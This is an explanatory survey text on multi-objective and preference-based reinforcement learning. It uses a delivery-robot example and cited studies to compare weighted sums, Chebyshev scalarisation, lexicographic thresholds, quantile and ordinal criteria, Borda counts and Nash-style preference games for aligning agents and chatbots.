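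Random choice isn't always acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, expect that patients would object to a doctor who picked medicines at random. They also rule out any dam policy that might drain the reservoir onto the town below, however good its other outcomes.

### Weighted sums

The most common utility function is a weighted sum, $w_1V_1 + \dots + w_kV_k$, with weights that add up to 1. It turns the reward vector into a scalar reward, so standard single-objective algorithms work. It also suits objectives that have market prices.

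No choice of weights makes the side street the best of the three routes. If the robot may randomize, the side street is no longer on the Pareto front, so leaving it out creates no gap there. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that the whole front can be built by mixing policies that are each best under some weights.

The weights may still give the owner little control. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, and the robot illustrates it. The robot takes the main road every day if the weight on speed is above 0.5, and the footpath every day if it is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two routes scores 5, so the algorithm may return any of them. An owner who wants the main road on 60% of days can't specify that by setting a weight.

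Designers often choose weights, train the agent, look at its behaviour and try again. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a clutch that had to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions with various settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the first study's.

### Distance to a target point

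*Chebyshev scalarisation* starts from a target point $z$, usually the best return on each objective taken separately. It then minimizes the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_i \; w_i\,|z_i - V_i(\pi)|.$$

The robot's target is (10, 10), a hypothetical route as fast as the main road and as quiet as the footpath. With equal weights, each route's score is its larger shortfall from the target, and the lowest score wins. The main road has shortfalls of 0 and 5, so it scores 5, as does the footpath. The side street has two shortfalls of 3, so it scores 3 and wins. It remains the best of the three for any weight on speed between 0.375 and 0.625.

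If the robot may randomize, the coin toss scores 2.5 and beats the side street. With a weight of $w$ on speed, the best policy now takes the main road with probability $w$. Qiu and colleagues prove that varying the weights in this formula reaches every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not policies may randomize. Some weights can also return a policy that is only weakly optimal, meaning that no other policy beats it on every objective at once.

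### Minimum requirements in order of importance

Money, time and carbon emissions have no common unit, and a designer may find it easier to state an acceptable level for each than to choose weights. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) studies a rule that uses such thresholds. The designer ranks the objectives and gives each one except the last a threshold $\tau_i$, above which further gains don't count. The agent compares the clipped values $\min(\tau_i, V_i)$ in order of importance, and moves on to the next objective only when they tie.

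Suppose the agent ranks quietness above speed, with a threshold of 4, so any higher quietness score counts as 4. The main road counts as 0, while the footpath and the side street both count as 4. The side street wins the tie because it scores 4 for speed and the footpath scores 0. A strict lexicographic order would have chosen the footpath, because its quietness score is 10 and the side street's is 4.

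An agent can learn such a policy with a variant of *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out the thresholded variant as a series of filters. With quietness as objective 1 and speed as objective 2, one version repeats these steps:

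1. In state $s$, look up $Q_1(s,a)$ and $Q_2(s,a)$ for every action.
2. Keep only the actions with the highest value of $\min(\tau_1, Q_1(s,a))$.
3. Among those, take the action with the highest $Q_2(s,a)$, or occasionally a random action in order to explore.
4. Observe the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and the next state $s'$.
5. Move $Q_1(s,a)$ towards $r_1 + \gamma \max Q_1(s',a')$, where the maximum covers all actions. Move $Q_2(s,a)$ towards $r_2 + \gamma \max Q_2(s',a')$, where it covers only the actions that pass the filter in $s'$.

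The restriction in the last step keeps the speed estimate from counting on fast but noisy actions that the filter will later reject.

This algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, because the Bellman equation behind ordinary Q-learning doesn't hold for thresholded goals. One reason is that the filter counts only future rewards. Suppose the robot has already earned 3 for quietness on this trip, and can finish along a quiet lane worth 2 more or a faster street worth 1 more. Either route would meet the threshold of 4, but the filter compares only the 2 and the 1, so it picks the slower lane. Adding the total so far to the state would fix this case.

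Tercan and Prabhu also found failures in tasks where reaching a goal is the agent's top priority and the other objectives measure the quality of its route. Their alternative adjusts the policy directly. Each adjustment improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, in a direction chosen to preserve the objectives ranked above it.

### The utility of averages and the average of utilities

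A minimum of 4 for quietness could apply to every trip or only to the average trip. Let $G$ be the list of returns from one run. The two criteria are

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\big].$$

These are the scalarised expected return (the utility of the averages) and the expected scalarised return (the average of the utilities). They agree whenever $u$ is a weighted sum. Suppose instead that the owner's utility is the square root of speed plus the square root of quietness, which rewards balance by degrees:

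| Policy | Average return | Utility of the averages | Average of the utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | (10, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Footpath | (0, 10) | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Side street | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 4.47 | 3.16 |

The coin toss ranks first by one criterion and ties for last by the other because its averages are balanced but every trip is either noisy or slow. *AETDICE* (2026) makes the general point that if a utility function that flattens as returns grow is applied to averages, it promotes balance only on average.

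Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals can make up for late ones, so the commuter should maximize the utility of the averages. If every late arrival brings a fine, each journey has to succeed by itself, so the commuter should maximize the average of the utilities. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a patient, who cares about the result of their own treatment rather than the average over all patients.

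The average of the utilities suits an owner who can say how much better one complete run is than another, while the utility of the averages suits an owner who can say how much better one long-run record is than another.

The two criteria also require different algorithms. To maximise the average of the utilities, an agent can rely on running totals of its rewards, as it could for caution about gains. Hayes and colleagues describe one method that simulates each run to its end, adds the rewards still to come to those already received, and applies the utility function to the total. An agent maximising the utility of the averages needs more than these totals, because whether the robot should take the main road today depends on how often it takes the footpath on other days. If the environment involves chance, the agent has to consider what it would do and receive in every other state.

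### Several timescales at once

Sometimes utility depends on a single step. In a car collision, for example, the risk of injury rises steeply with the force, and many light bumps don't add up to the harm of one crash. Mertens and colleagues argue that utility in a single problem can depend on steps, runs and long-run averages together, with toxic exposure as their example.

In one simulation, an agent assigns three workers to three tasks every day for 30 days. A worker's dose is the toxicity of the task (70, 25 or 10) times one minus the worker's skill (0.75, 0.6 or 0.2), plus noise. Utility falls steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month. Three agents were each trained on a single criterion, and a fourth on the product of all three, with three random seeds per agent.

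The agent that considered single days kept workers on the tasks that matched their skill, which gave the most skilled worker about 17.5 a day, under the daily limit, but about 525 a month. The agent that maximized the average utility of a month rotated the workers, so each received about 400 a month, with some days over the daily limit. The agent that maximized the utility of the average month protected the two more skilled workers at the third's expense. The fourth agent disadvantaged the third worker even more.

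Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection, which the daily or monthly criterion alone would not reveal. But their utility function encourages sacrificing one worker because it adds up the workers' utilities. A worker exactly at the limit of 400 contributes 0.5, so three such workers total 1.5, whereas two workers far below the limit total nearly 2 even if the third contributes 0. Monthly doses vary little around their averages, so the same arithmetic applies to both monthly criteria. The difference between those two agents is probably due partly to their learning algorithms.

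### Which compromises the algorithms find

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compares weighted sums with Chebyshev scalarisation in two simulated worlds. In one of them, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine loses 1 point for every step and finds larger treasures farther away. The version they used has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, and those between the two extremes resemble the side street. Shah and Jeewa ran Q-learning with 11 weightings for 400,000 steps each and averaged the results over ten trials. They also ran *Pareto Q-learning*, which stores several undominated lists of returns for each action instead of combining the objectives.

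| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |

*Hypervolume* measures how much of the space of possible returns the solutions dominate. The complete front has a hypervolume of 801.84. The weighted sum finds only the two extreme solutions but still reaches 97% of that value, so a high hypervolume does not show that a compromise is available to the owner.

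Theory predicts the result for the weighted sum. The Chebyshev formula can select any of the compromises when it compares complete policies, but here Q-learning applied it one action at a time, which doesn't guarantee that it can select them all.

The missing solutions matter mostly to an owner who wants a balanced result on every dive, not just on average. The two extremes return (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64), so choosing between them by coin toss before each dive returns about (9.8, −4.8) on average. That average is better on both objectives than (6.78, −7.46), the one solution that Pareto Q-learning missed.

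In the second world, Four-Room, an agent collects three kinds of shape, and the true Pareto front is unknown. The weighted sum did better, with a hypervolume of 71 against 49 for Chebyshev. Shah and Jeewa's results table lists 12 solutions for the weighted sum and 9 for Chebyshev, though their text gives 14 and 11. Both sets of counts are low for 64 weightings. Many weightings produced the same policy as another or no useful policy. Pareto Q-learning did not scale to the larger number of states and actions.

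### Learning separate rewards from people

In all these experiments, a designer wrote the reward for each objective. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the rewards from several teachers who want different things. The agent first explores without any reward, to collect varied behaviour. Each teacher then compares pairs of short clips, and the method uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit a separate reward model to each teacher's answers. It trains a set of policies on the learned rewards, and each policy has its own weights on the teachers. The method alternates between asking questions and training, and recalculates the rewards of all stored experience after each round of questions.

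LEMUR was tested on a simulated lander, two running robots and a robot arm that closes a drawer. In each task, two scripted teachers disagreed, for example about whether to run fast or save energy. An agent trained on the teachers' pooled answers made little progress, as did one trained on the average of the two learned rewards. LEMUR came closest to an agent with access to the teachers' true rewards. The next-best method, PbMORL, learns a vector reward from pooled answers. LEMUR's hypervolume was clearly larger than PbMORL's on one running robot (3.67 million against 2.27 million), but the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other on the other three tasks.

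For each teacher, Adikari and colleagues score LEMUR using whichever of its six policies serves that teacher best. This gives LEMUR an advantage in the comparison with single-policy methods, and high scores for both teachers don't show that any one policy satisfies both.

The default budget was 3,900 comparisons per teacher. On the other running robot, 260 were enough for adequate policies, and performance remained reasonable when up to 15% of the answers were wrong. In a small test with human answers, the authors acted as teachers and each gave 200 answers in under half an hour. One asked for fast running and the other for calm movement, and LEMUR produced a policy that balanced the two. This shows that the method can work with human answers, but these teachers knew the system well.

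A single person can also have several objectives in mind. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let that person answer "incomparable" when each of two histories is better in some respect. Let $\delta$ be the list of differences in utility between the first history and the second, on $d$ objectives. Their extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives each possible answer a score $h$:

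$$h_{\text{first}} = \tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \quad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \quad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \quad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma\sqrt{d}\,\operatorname{std}(\delta) + \beta.$$

The probability of an answer is proportional to $e^h$. The standard deviation of $\delta$ is large when the objectives disagree, and $\gamma$ (not a discount factor here) sets how strongly the person reacts to this disagreement. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily the person answers "equal" or "incomparable".

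With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, comparing the main road with the footpath gives $\delta = (10, −10)$ and scores of 0, 0, 1 and 14.1, so the owner will almost certainly answer "incomparable". Comparing the side street with a route worth (1, 1) gives $\delta = (3, 3)$, and the owner picks the side street 84% of the time.

Even unlimited answers determine the conflict between objectives only up to scale, though they do determine the sum of the utilities. With two objectives, the answers also can't identify which is which. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives fit equally well. In the two-objective case, every policy that is best under some weighting of the learned rewards is also best under some weighting of the true ones, although the method may miss part of the front. These theorems assume that people's utilities are linear in features the designer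 already knows. Drago and colleagues also prove that any model that treats incomparability sensibly makes the fitting problem non-convex, so training may stop at a suboptimal solution.

### Language models

Developers of language models use the same rules. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) describes a common starting point, in which separate reward models score a response for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a weighted sum combines the scores. Training a separate model for each weighting takes a lot of computation, so *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains a single model that takes the weights as an input. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of policy for games and simulated robots, and finds that it learns better if it is also trained on rewards outside the weighted sums it will need. *Beyond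 Compromise* (2026) estimates value separately for each preference, which shows which objectives each choice of word fragment helps or harms.

With fixed weights, an easy objective may also reach its ceiling early in training and keep using up learning capacity, according to *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026). That paper aims directly for Pareto-optimal trade-offs. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) instead maximizes one main objective and sets an adjustable lower bound on each of the others. Its 1.3-billion-parameter models earned higher rewards than the baselines and Pareto-dominated them.

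A minimum for average harmlessness would still permit some very harmful responses if the rest made up for them. Someone who asks a chatbot one medical question is in the same position as the patient with one treatment, and needs the minimum to apply to every response.

### Supplying the trade-off later

Someone still has to supply the trade-off in all these methods, so a defender of scalar rewards can fairly object that the methods only move the difficulty of reward design elsewhere.

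The usual reply is that people can choose later, when they know more. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) imagine a mining company that could put most of its workforce into a risky exploration. If the exploration fails, the company will break its contracts, and nobody knows how much the damage to its reputation would cost. With a scalar reward, someone has to put a figure on that cost before training starts. If the agent instead learns policies for many possible figures in parallel, the managers can compare the policies before deciding. They can also switch policies later without retraining, as in the review-and-adjust cycle. Vamplew and colleagues would extend this to tasks with one reward, where users could choose among discount rates or attitudes to risk in the same way. They offer this as a proposal and don't test whether people choose better.

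Separate returns also make a bad decision easier to diagnose. Hayes and colleagues describe a robot that breaks a vase. A scalar agent could report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. An agent with separate returns could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then judge whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave it too much weight.

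Letting the user choose a policy after the algorithm has found a set of them works best when the set is small. For a large or continuous set, Hayes and colleagues suggest asking the user to compare some of the options and fitting a utility function to the answers, which means learning a graded preference from comparisons. The user can also choose only from the policies the algorithm has found, and an algorithm that uses weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal policies.

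## The case for objectives built from comparisons alone

Many designers can rank outcomes but can't say how much better one is than another. If they have to write a reward function, they make up the missing numbers, and the agent acts on strengths of preference that nobody holds. Advocates of ordinal methods would rather give the agent only the comparisons that people can make.

### Made-up numbers

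Suppose the parcel robot's owner grades each delivery as bad, fair or good. One route always leads to a fair delivery, and another leads to a bad or a good one with equal probability. Three designers each write down rewards in the right order:

| Rewards for bad, fair, good | Sure "fair" | Even chance of bad or good | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 1, 2, 10 | 2 | 5.5 | The gamble |
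| 1, 9, 10 | 9 | 5.5 | The sure "fair" |

An owner who knows only the order has no reason to pick one row over another. Even choosing the first row, with its equal spacing, means assuming something about strength, namely that "fair" lies exactly halfway between the extremes.

In *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, Weng (2011) finds the same reversal in a task with many steps, where replacing rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with 0, 9 and 10 changes the best policy.

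One response is to keep the numerical reward but ask people for less information about it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) aims to find good policies from rewards specified as imprecisely as possible. *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) uses an algorithm that asks questions as it plans, and proves that the number of questions grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Ordinal methods go further and try to do without numerical rewards.

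### What an order settles by itself

Some policies are better than others whatever the numbers are. Drago, Mussi and Metelli, in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, work out which ones. List all histories from best to worst, and let $d_\pi(i)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ produces the $i$th. Then $\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi'$ under every utility function that respects the order exactly when

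$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_\pi(i) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\pi'}(i) \quad\text{for every } n.$$

For every $n$, $\pi$ must be at least as likely as the alternative policy to produce one of the $n$ best histories. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance.

The test leaves many pairs of policies unranked. The gamble between bad and good has the higher chance of "good", but the sure route has the higher chance of "fair or better", so neither dominates. Dash and recharge are another such pair.

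If people also decline to compare some histories, the policy has to pass the test for every complete ranking that fits their answers. Drago and colleagues know of no efficient way to check this and suspect none exists.

Preference-based reinforcement learning, which trains agents on comparisons between histories, can go beyond dominance in three ways. The agent can learn a policy directly from the comparisons, fit a utility to whole histories, or fit a Markov reward. According to Drago and colleagues, each option makes planning easier than the one before it but represents fewer preferences. The last two options reintroduce numbers. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective* (2017) shows how to postpone choosing these numbers by treating a problem with unknown reward values as one with several objectives, provided that utilities add up over time and expected utility ranks the policies. An agent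 without any numbers still needs a rule for choosing between policies when neither dominates.

### A record to beat

To apply Weng's first rule, the agent first works out how often it expects to receive each grade under each policy, with later grades discounted if the designer wishes. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise replaces the usual sum of rewards with a distribution over grades, and uses that distribution in Q-learning with neural networks.

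The designer then picks a reference record. A policy's score is the probability that a grade drawn at random from its own record is at least as good as one drawn from the reference.

Suppose the reference is a human courier whose past deliveries were 10% bad, 70% fair and 20% good. A bad delivery equals or beats 10% of those deliveries, a fair one 80%, and a good one all of them. A guaranteed fair delivery scores 0.8, while a gamble with even odds of bad or good scores the average of 0.1 and 1, which is 0.55. If the courier's deliveries had been 50% bad, 10% fair and 40% good, the gamble would score higher, at 0.75 against 0.6.

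Weng acknowledges that these scores are ordinary numerical rewards. He proves that a number for each grade must exist if the ranking of records is complete and transitive, ignores whatever two records have in common, and lets enough of one advantage outweigh any other. In *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), he adds that equally spaced rewards correspond to a reference with equal shares of every grade. He also concedes that the method moves the difficulty from choosing rewards to choosing a reference.

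That can still help, because a designer may already have a suitable record. Weng suggests an acceptable path through dangerous terrain, or the recorded games of a good human player. But in the second courier's record, "fair" is only 0.1 above "bad" because few of that courier's deliveries were fair. The gap doesn't measure how much the owner minds a bad delivery.

Two policies can be compared directly, without the reference, by which one more often gets the better grade. Weng shows that this rule can produce a cycle. Suppose there are five grades. Policy X gets the second-best grade 51% of the time and the worst 49% of the time. Policy Y always gets the middle grade. Policy Z gets the best grade 49% of the time and the second-worst 51% of the time. X beats Y with probability 51%, Y beats Z with probability 51%, and Z beats X with probability 74%. The rule therefore produces no best policy,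 even though the owner's ranking of the grades is consistent.

### Aiming at a quantile

Weng's second rule sets a share $\tau$, orders the policy's grades from worst to best, and maximizes the grade at that point in the order. With $\tau = 0.5$, this is the median. With $\tau = 0.05$, the agent maximizes the grade that it reaches or exceeds 95% of the time.

Any other numbers in the same order would give the same result, so this objective is ordinal. However, the choice between the two routes now depends on $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.4$ the gamble counts as "bad" and loses to the sure "fair", and at 0.6 it counts as "good" and wins. At 0.5 its median could be either, so the owner has to supply a further rule.

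A quantile also ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. An owner who compares options by their median outcome prefers a 51% chance of "good" and a 49% chance of "bad" to a certain "fair", even if "bad" means that the robot is destroyed.

The median can reverse a preference when the same third option is mixed into both sides, which violates independence. Weng gives these figures:

| Policy | Bad | Fair | Good | Median |
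|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48% | 0% | 52% | Good |
| Second | 38% | 62% | 0% | Fair |
| Third | 60% | 40% | 0% | Bad |
| Even mixture of first and third | 54% | 20% | 26% | Bad |
| Even mixture of second and third | 49% | 51% | 0% | Fair |

A robot at a junction where it can choose between the first two policies should pick the first. But if the robot is still at the depot, with an even chance of reaching that junction and otherwise having to follow the third policy, it should plan to pick the second. Weng proves that for any starting state, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal, but the agent may want to abandon it along the way. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2017) gives an algorithm for finding quantile-optimal policies and tests it on random problems and on the control of a data centre.

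### Optimal policies where no reward exists

An agent needs some protection against such reversals, but not as much as full independence provides. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) studies tasks with finitely many observations, actions and steps, where the next observation may depend on the whole history. The goal is a ranking of lotteries over complete histories. A policy is optimal if, from every history that can occur, no other policy leads to a better lottery.

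Their theorem has two conditions, which apply to lotteries over histories that can occur in the environment. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must be *consistent*. If B is at least as good as A, then for any lottery C and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha B + (1-\alpha)\,C \;\succeq\; \alpha A + (1-\alpha)\,C.$$

Independence also requires the converse, so a strict preference between A and B stays strict after mixing. Under consistency, it can become a tie but cannot reverse. The theorem doesn't require continuity.

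Under these conditions, some deterministic policy is optimal. There is also a recursive test. Let $D^\pi(h)$ be the lottery that results from following $\pi$ after history $h$, and $D^\pi(h \cdot a)$ the lottery from first taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$. The policy is optimal if

$$D^\pi(h) \succeq D^\pi(h \cdot a)$$

for every action and every history that can occur. The agent can therefore plan backwards from the last step, because a better continuation never makes the whole plan worse. When the preferences come from a reward, Bellman's usual equations follow from this result.

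A goal that satisfies these conditions but violates independence or continuity has an optimal policy, but no reward can express it, even one that depends on the whole history. One of Colaço Carr and colleagues' examples concerns unacceptable risk. Suppose the robot's owner prefers every safe plan to any plan that might injure someone. The owner ranks risky plans only by the probability of injury and safe plans by their expected utility, so an on-time delivery beats a late one if both are safe. If a faulty depot door injures someone with probability 1% whatever the robot does later, both deliveries carry the same risk, and the owner is indifferent between them. An expected reward can't reproduce this indifference, because 99% of the difference in reward between the two deliveries would remain.

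This example also shows how odd such a goal can be, since an unavoidable risk makes the owner stop caring about punctuality. The other example, a lexicographic goal with two objectives, is more familiar. It satisfies independence but violates continuity.

Without consistency, a complete and transitive ranking does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In Colaço Carr and colleagues' counterexample, the goal at the start is to take a certain action as rarely as possible, but after a particular opening the goal is to take it as often as possible. No policy can satisfy both goals after that opening.

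The theorem doesn't need a reward number, but it requires much more than a ranking of outcomes. Someone must be able to rank lotteries, which earlier revealed how much better the robot's owner considered a late delivery than none. The ranking in the injury example even uses expected utility for the safe plans. Colaço Carr and colleagues take the ranking as given and leave open whether agents can perform well without learning a reward model. An optimal policy may also need to remember the whole history. The researchers prove that limited memory is enough if the ranking depends only on how often each combination of remembered features and actions occurs, and if those features contain everything needed to predict what comes next.

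### Three responses in a circle

Comparisons from people may not even be transitive. Suppose three annotators rank three chatbot responses. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the eighteenth century.

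Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use these proportions to show what a scalar reward can't fit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds of the preference, which for a probability of 2/3 is $\log\frac{2/3}{1/3} = \log 2$. Around the circle, the differences between any three rewards cancel:

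$$\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + \big(r(B)-r(C)\big) + \big(r(C)-r(A)\big) = 0.$$

To match the data, the sum would have to be $3\log 2$, or about 2.08. The best-fitting reward gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair.

A reward model for language usually has two parts. An encoder turns each response into a list of features, and a small final layer turns the features into a score. If two responses have the same features, they must get the same score. Dong and colleagues split the model's avoidable error accordingly. Let $\bar p$ be the share of annotators who prefer one response to another, $\tilde p$ the average of that share over all pairs that look the same to the encoder, and $\sigma(\Delta r)$ the model's prediction. Then

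$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the second probability predicts the first. The embedding loss comes from distinctions that the encoder discards. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce.

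In the three-response example, an encoder that can't tell A from C averages A's 2/3 chance of beating B with C's 1/3 chance to get 1/2. This averaging hides the circular preference, and the whole error of about 0.057 per comparison is embedding loss. With an encoder that distinguishes all three responses, the error is the same size but is entirely agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues proved that, as the encoder gets richer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They tested this on simulated annotators, joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgments of chatbot conversations. As the number of dimensions increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

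They conclude that an encoder can be too rich, but cycles alone can't explain why an encoder of intermediate richness would do best. If a richer encoder keeps every distinction that a simpler one makes, the final layer can produce the same scores without using the extra features, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. If the total reached in training does rise, training probably didn't find the best scores.

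*Direct preference optimization* trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because the trained model's probabilities imply a score for each response. Dong and colleagues prove a similar split for this method.

### A game between policies

A *general preference model* removes the restriction by taking both responses as input together. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the usual way to fit one. Training works as it does for the Bradley–Terry model, but a neural network $U(y, y')$ replaces the difference $r(y) - r(y')$. The model can then represent all three majorities in the circle.

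It doesn't say which response to give, because each one loses to another. *Nash learning from human feedback* therefore treats the choice as a game. Two policies each produce a response, and the policy whose response people prefer wins. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the average probability that $\pi$ wins. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees a solution. The solution wins at least half the time on average against any opponent, and researchers call it a *von Neumann winner*. Voting theorists call the same idea a *maximal lottery*.

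For the three responses, the solution gives each one a third of the time. It beats A, for example, with probability $(1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2$. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the solution must be random whenever no response has a majority over each of the others. Randomness may suit a request for a story better than a medical question.

In practice, the game usually penalizes each policy for moving away from the original model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies this form of the game to image generators. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) avoids retraining. Its algorithm, Best-of-Nash, samples several candidate responses, uses a preference model to compare every pair, solves the game among the candidates by linear programming, and samples the answer from the resulting probability distribution. In tests on three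 datasets, this algorithm and a faster variant clearly improved on the original model, and on one dataset they matched a retrained model's win rate. The guarantee weakens as the preference model's errors grow, or if the original model rarely produces good candidates.

The game allows cycles among responses, but it still has to compare lotteries by averaging win probabilities. Suppose A beats B with probability 90%, while B beats C and C beats A with probability 60% each. The solution then gives C two thirds of the time, and A and B a sixth each. If A beat B by only 60%, all three would get a third. The sizes of the majorities therefore act as cardinal information, although they reflect only how many people prefer a response, not how strongly.

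### Whose comparisons they are

Pooled comparisons also combine answers from people who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, including who is answering, what criterion they apply, and their momentary errors.

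A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to comparison data provably ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability of being preferred to the alternatives, if the data is unlimited, pairs are drawn uniformly at random, and the model can give each response any score. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) defines the best action as the one with the highest Borda count when rewards are only ordinal.

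The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 100% | 63% |
| C | 40% | 0% | 50% | 30% |

The fitted reward ranks B first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The game between policies would yield A, which beats both of its rivals. If C were removed from the data, the fitted reward would also rank A first, even though nobody had changed their mind about A and B. The Borda count in effect treats the minority's placing of C between B and A as a sign that they strongly prefer B to A. This is a guess, and it depends on which responses the designers happened to include.

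Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms those who need the money. When there are only two responses to compare, the Borda count and the game both favour the one that most users prefer.

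Annotators may also gain by misreporting their preferences to influence the model. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single one, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. In a test on data where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without being given any information about it. Penalizing responses with uncertain scores also made the preference model much less likely to favour answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

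If the model could see each student's income, it could learn separate preferences for the two groups. But a designer choosing one response for everyone would still need to know how much the grant information matters to each group. Collecting more comparisons can't show this, because the comparisons would be the same even if the information were only a minor convenience to low-income students. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to numerical ratings of utility by least squares would recover the average utility of each response, but annotators would have to supply those ratings.

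## The case for measuring the strength of preferences

Numerical ratings would let a designer weigh a large benefit to a few students against a small annoyance to many. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected similar data on chatbot responses by asking people how much they would pay to get the better of two answers. They argue that developers need such data even to satisfy a single person, because training improves some answers at the expense of others. When they trained a chatbot with direct preference optimization (DPO) and tracked 100 test comparisons, the average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

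### Agreeing on every prompt but not on the chatbot

Suppose a developer has to choose between two chatbots that differ on only two prompts. On one prompt, the first chatbot gives correct medical advice and the second gives dangerous advice. On the other, the first makes a spelling mistake and the second doesn't. A nurse prefers the first chatbot, and a proofreader who never asks medical questions prefers the second, but they agree on which response to each prompt is better.

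The nurse and the proofreader would therefore give the same answer to every comparison of two responses to the same prompt. A training method that receives only these comparisons gets identical data from both, so it has to return the same chatbot for both, and one of them would prefer a different one. Whitfill and Slocum use this argument to prove that no algorithm can always pick the preferred model from ordinal comparisons alone, however many it receives.

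They assume that a person's preferences over whole chatbots satisfy the four expected-utility axioms. The value of a chatbot $\pi$ is then

$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Multiplying all the rewards for one prompt by ten makes that prompt ten times as important, but leaves every preference between responses to it unchanged. Even choices between lotteries over responses to that prompt would not reveal the factor.

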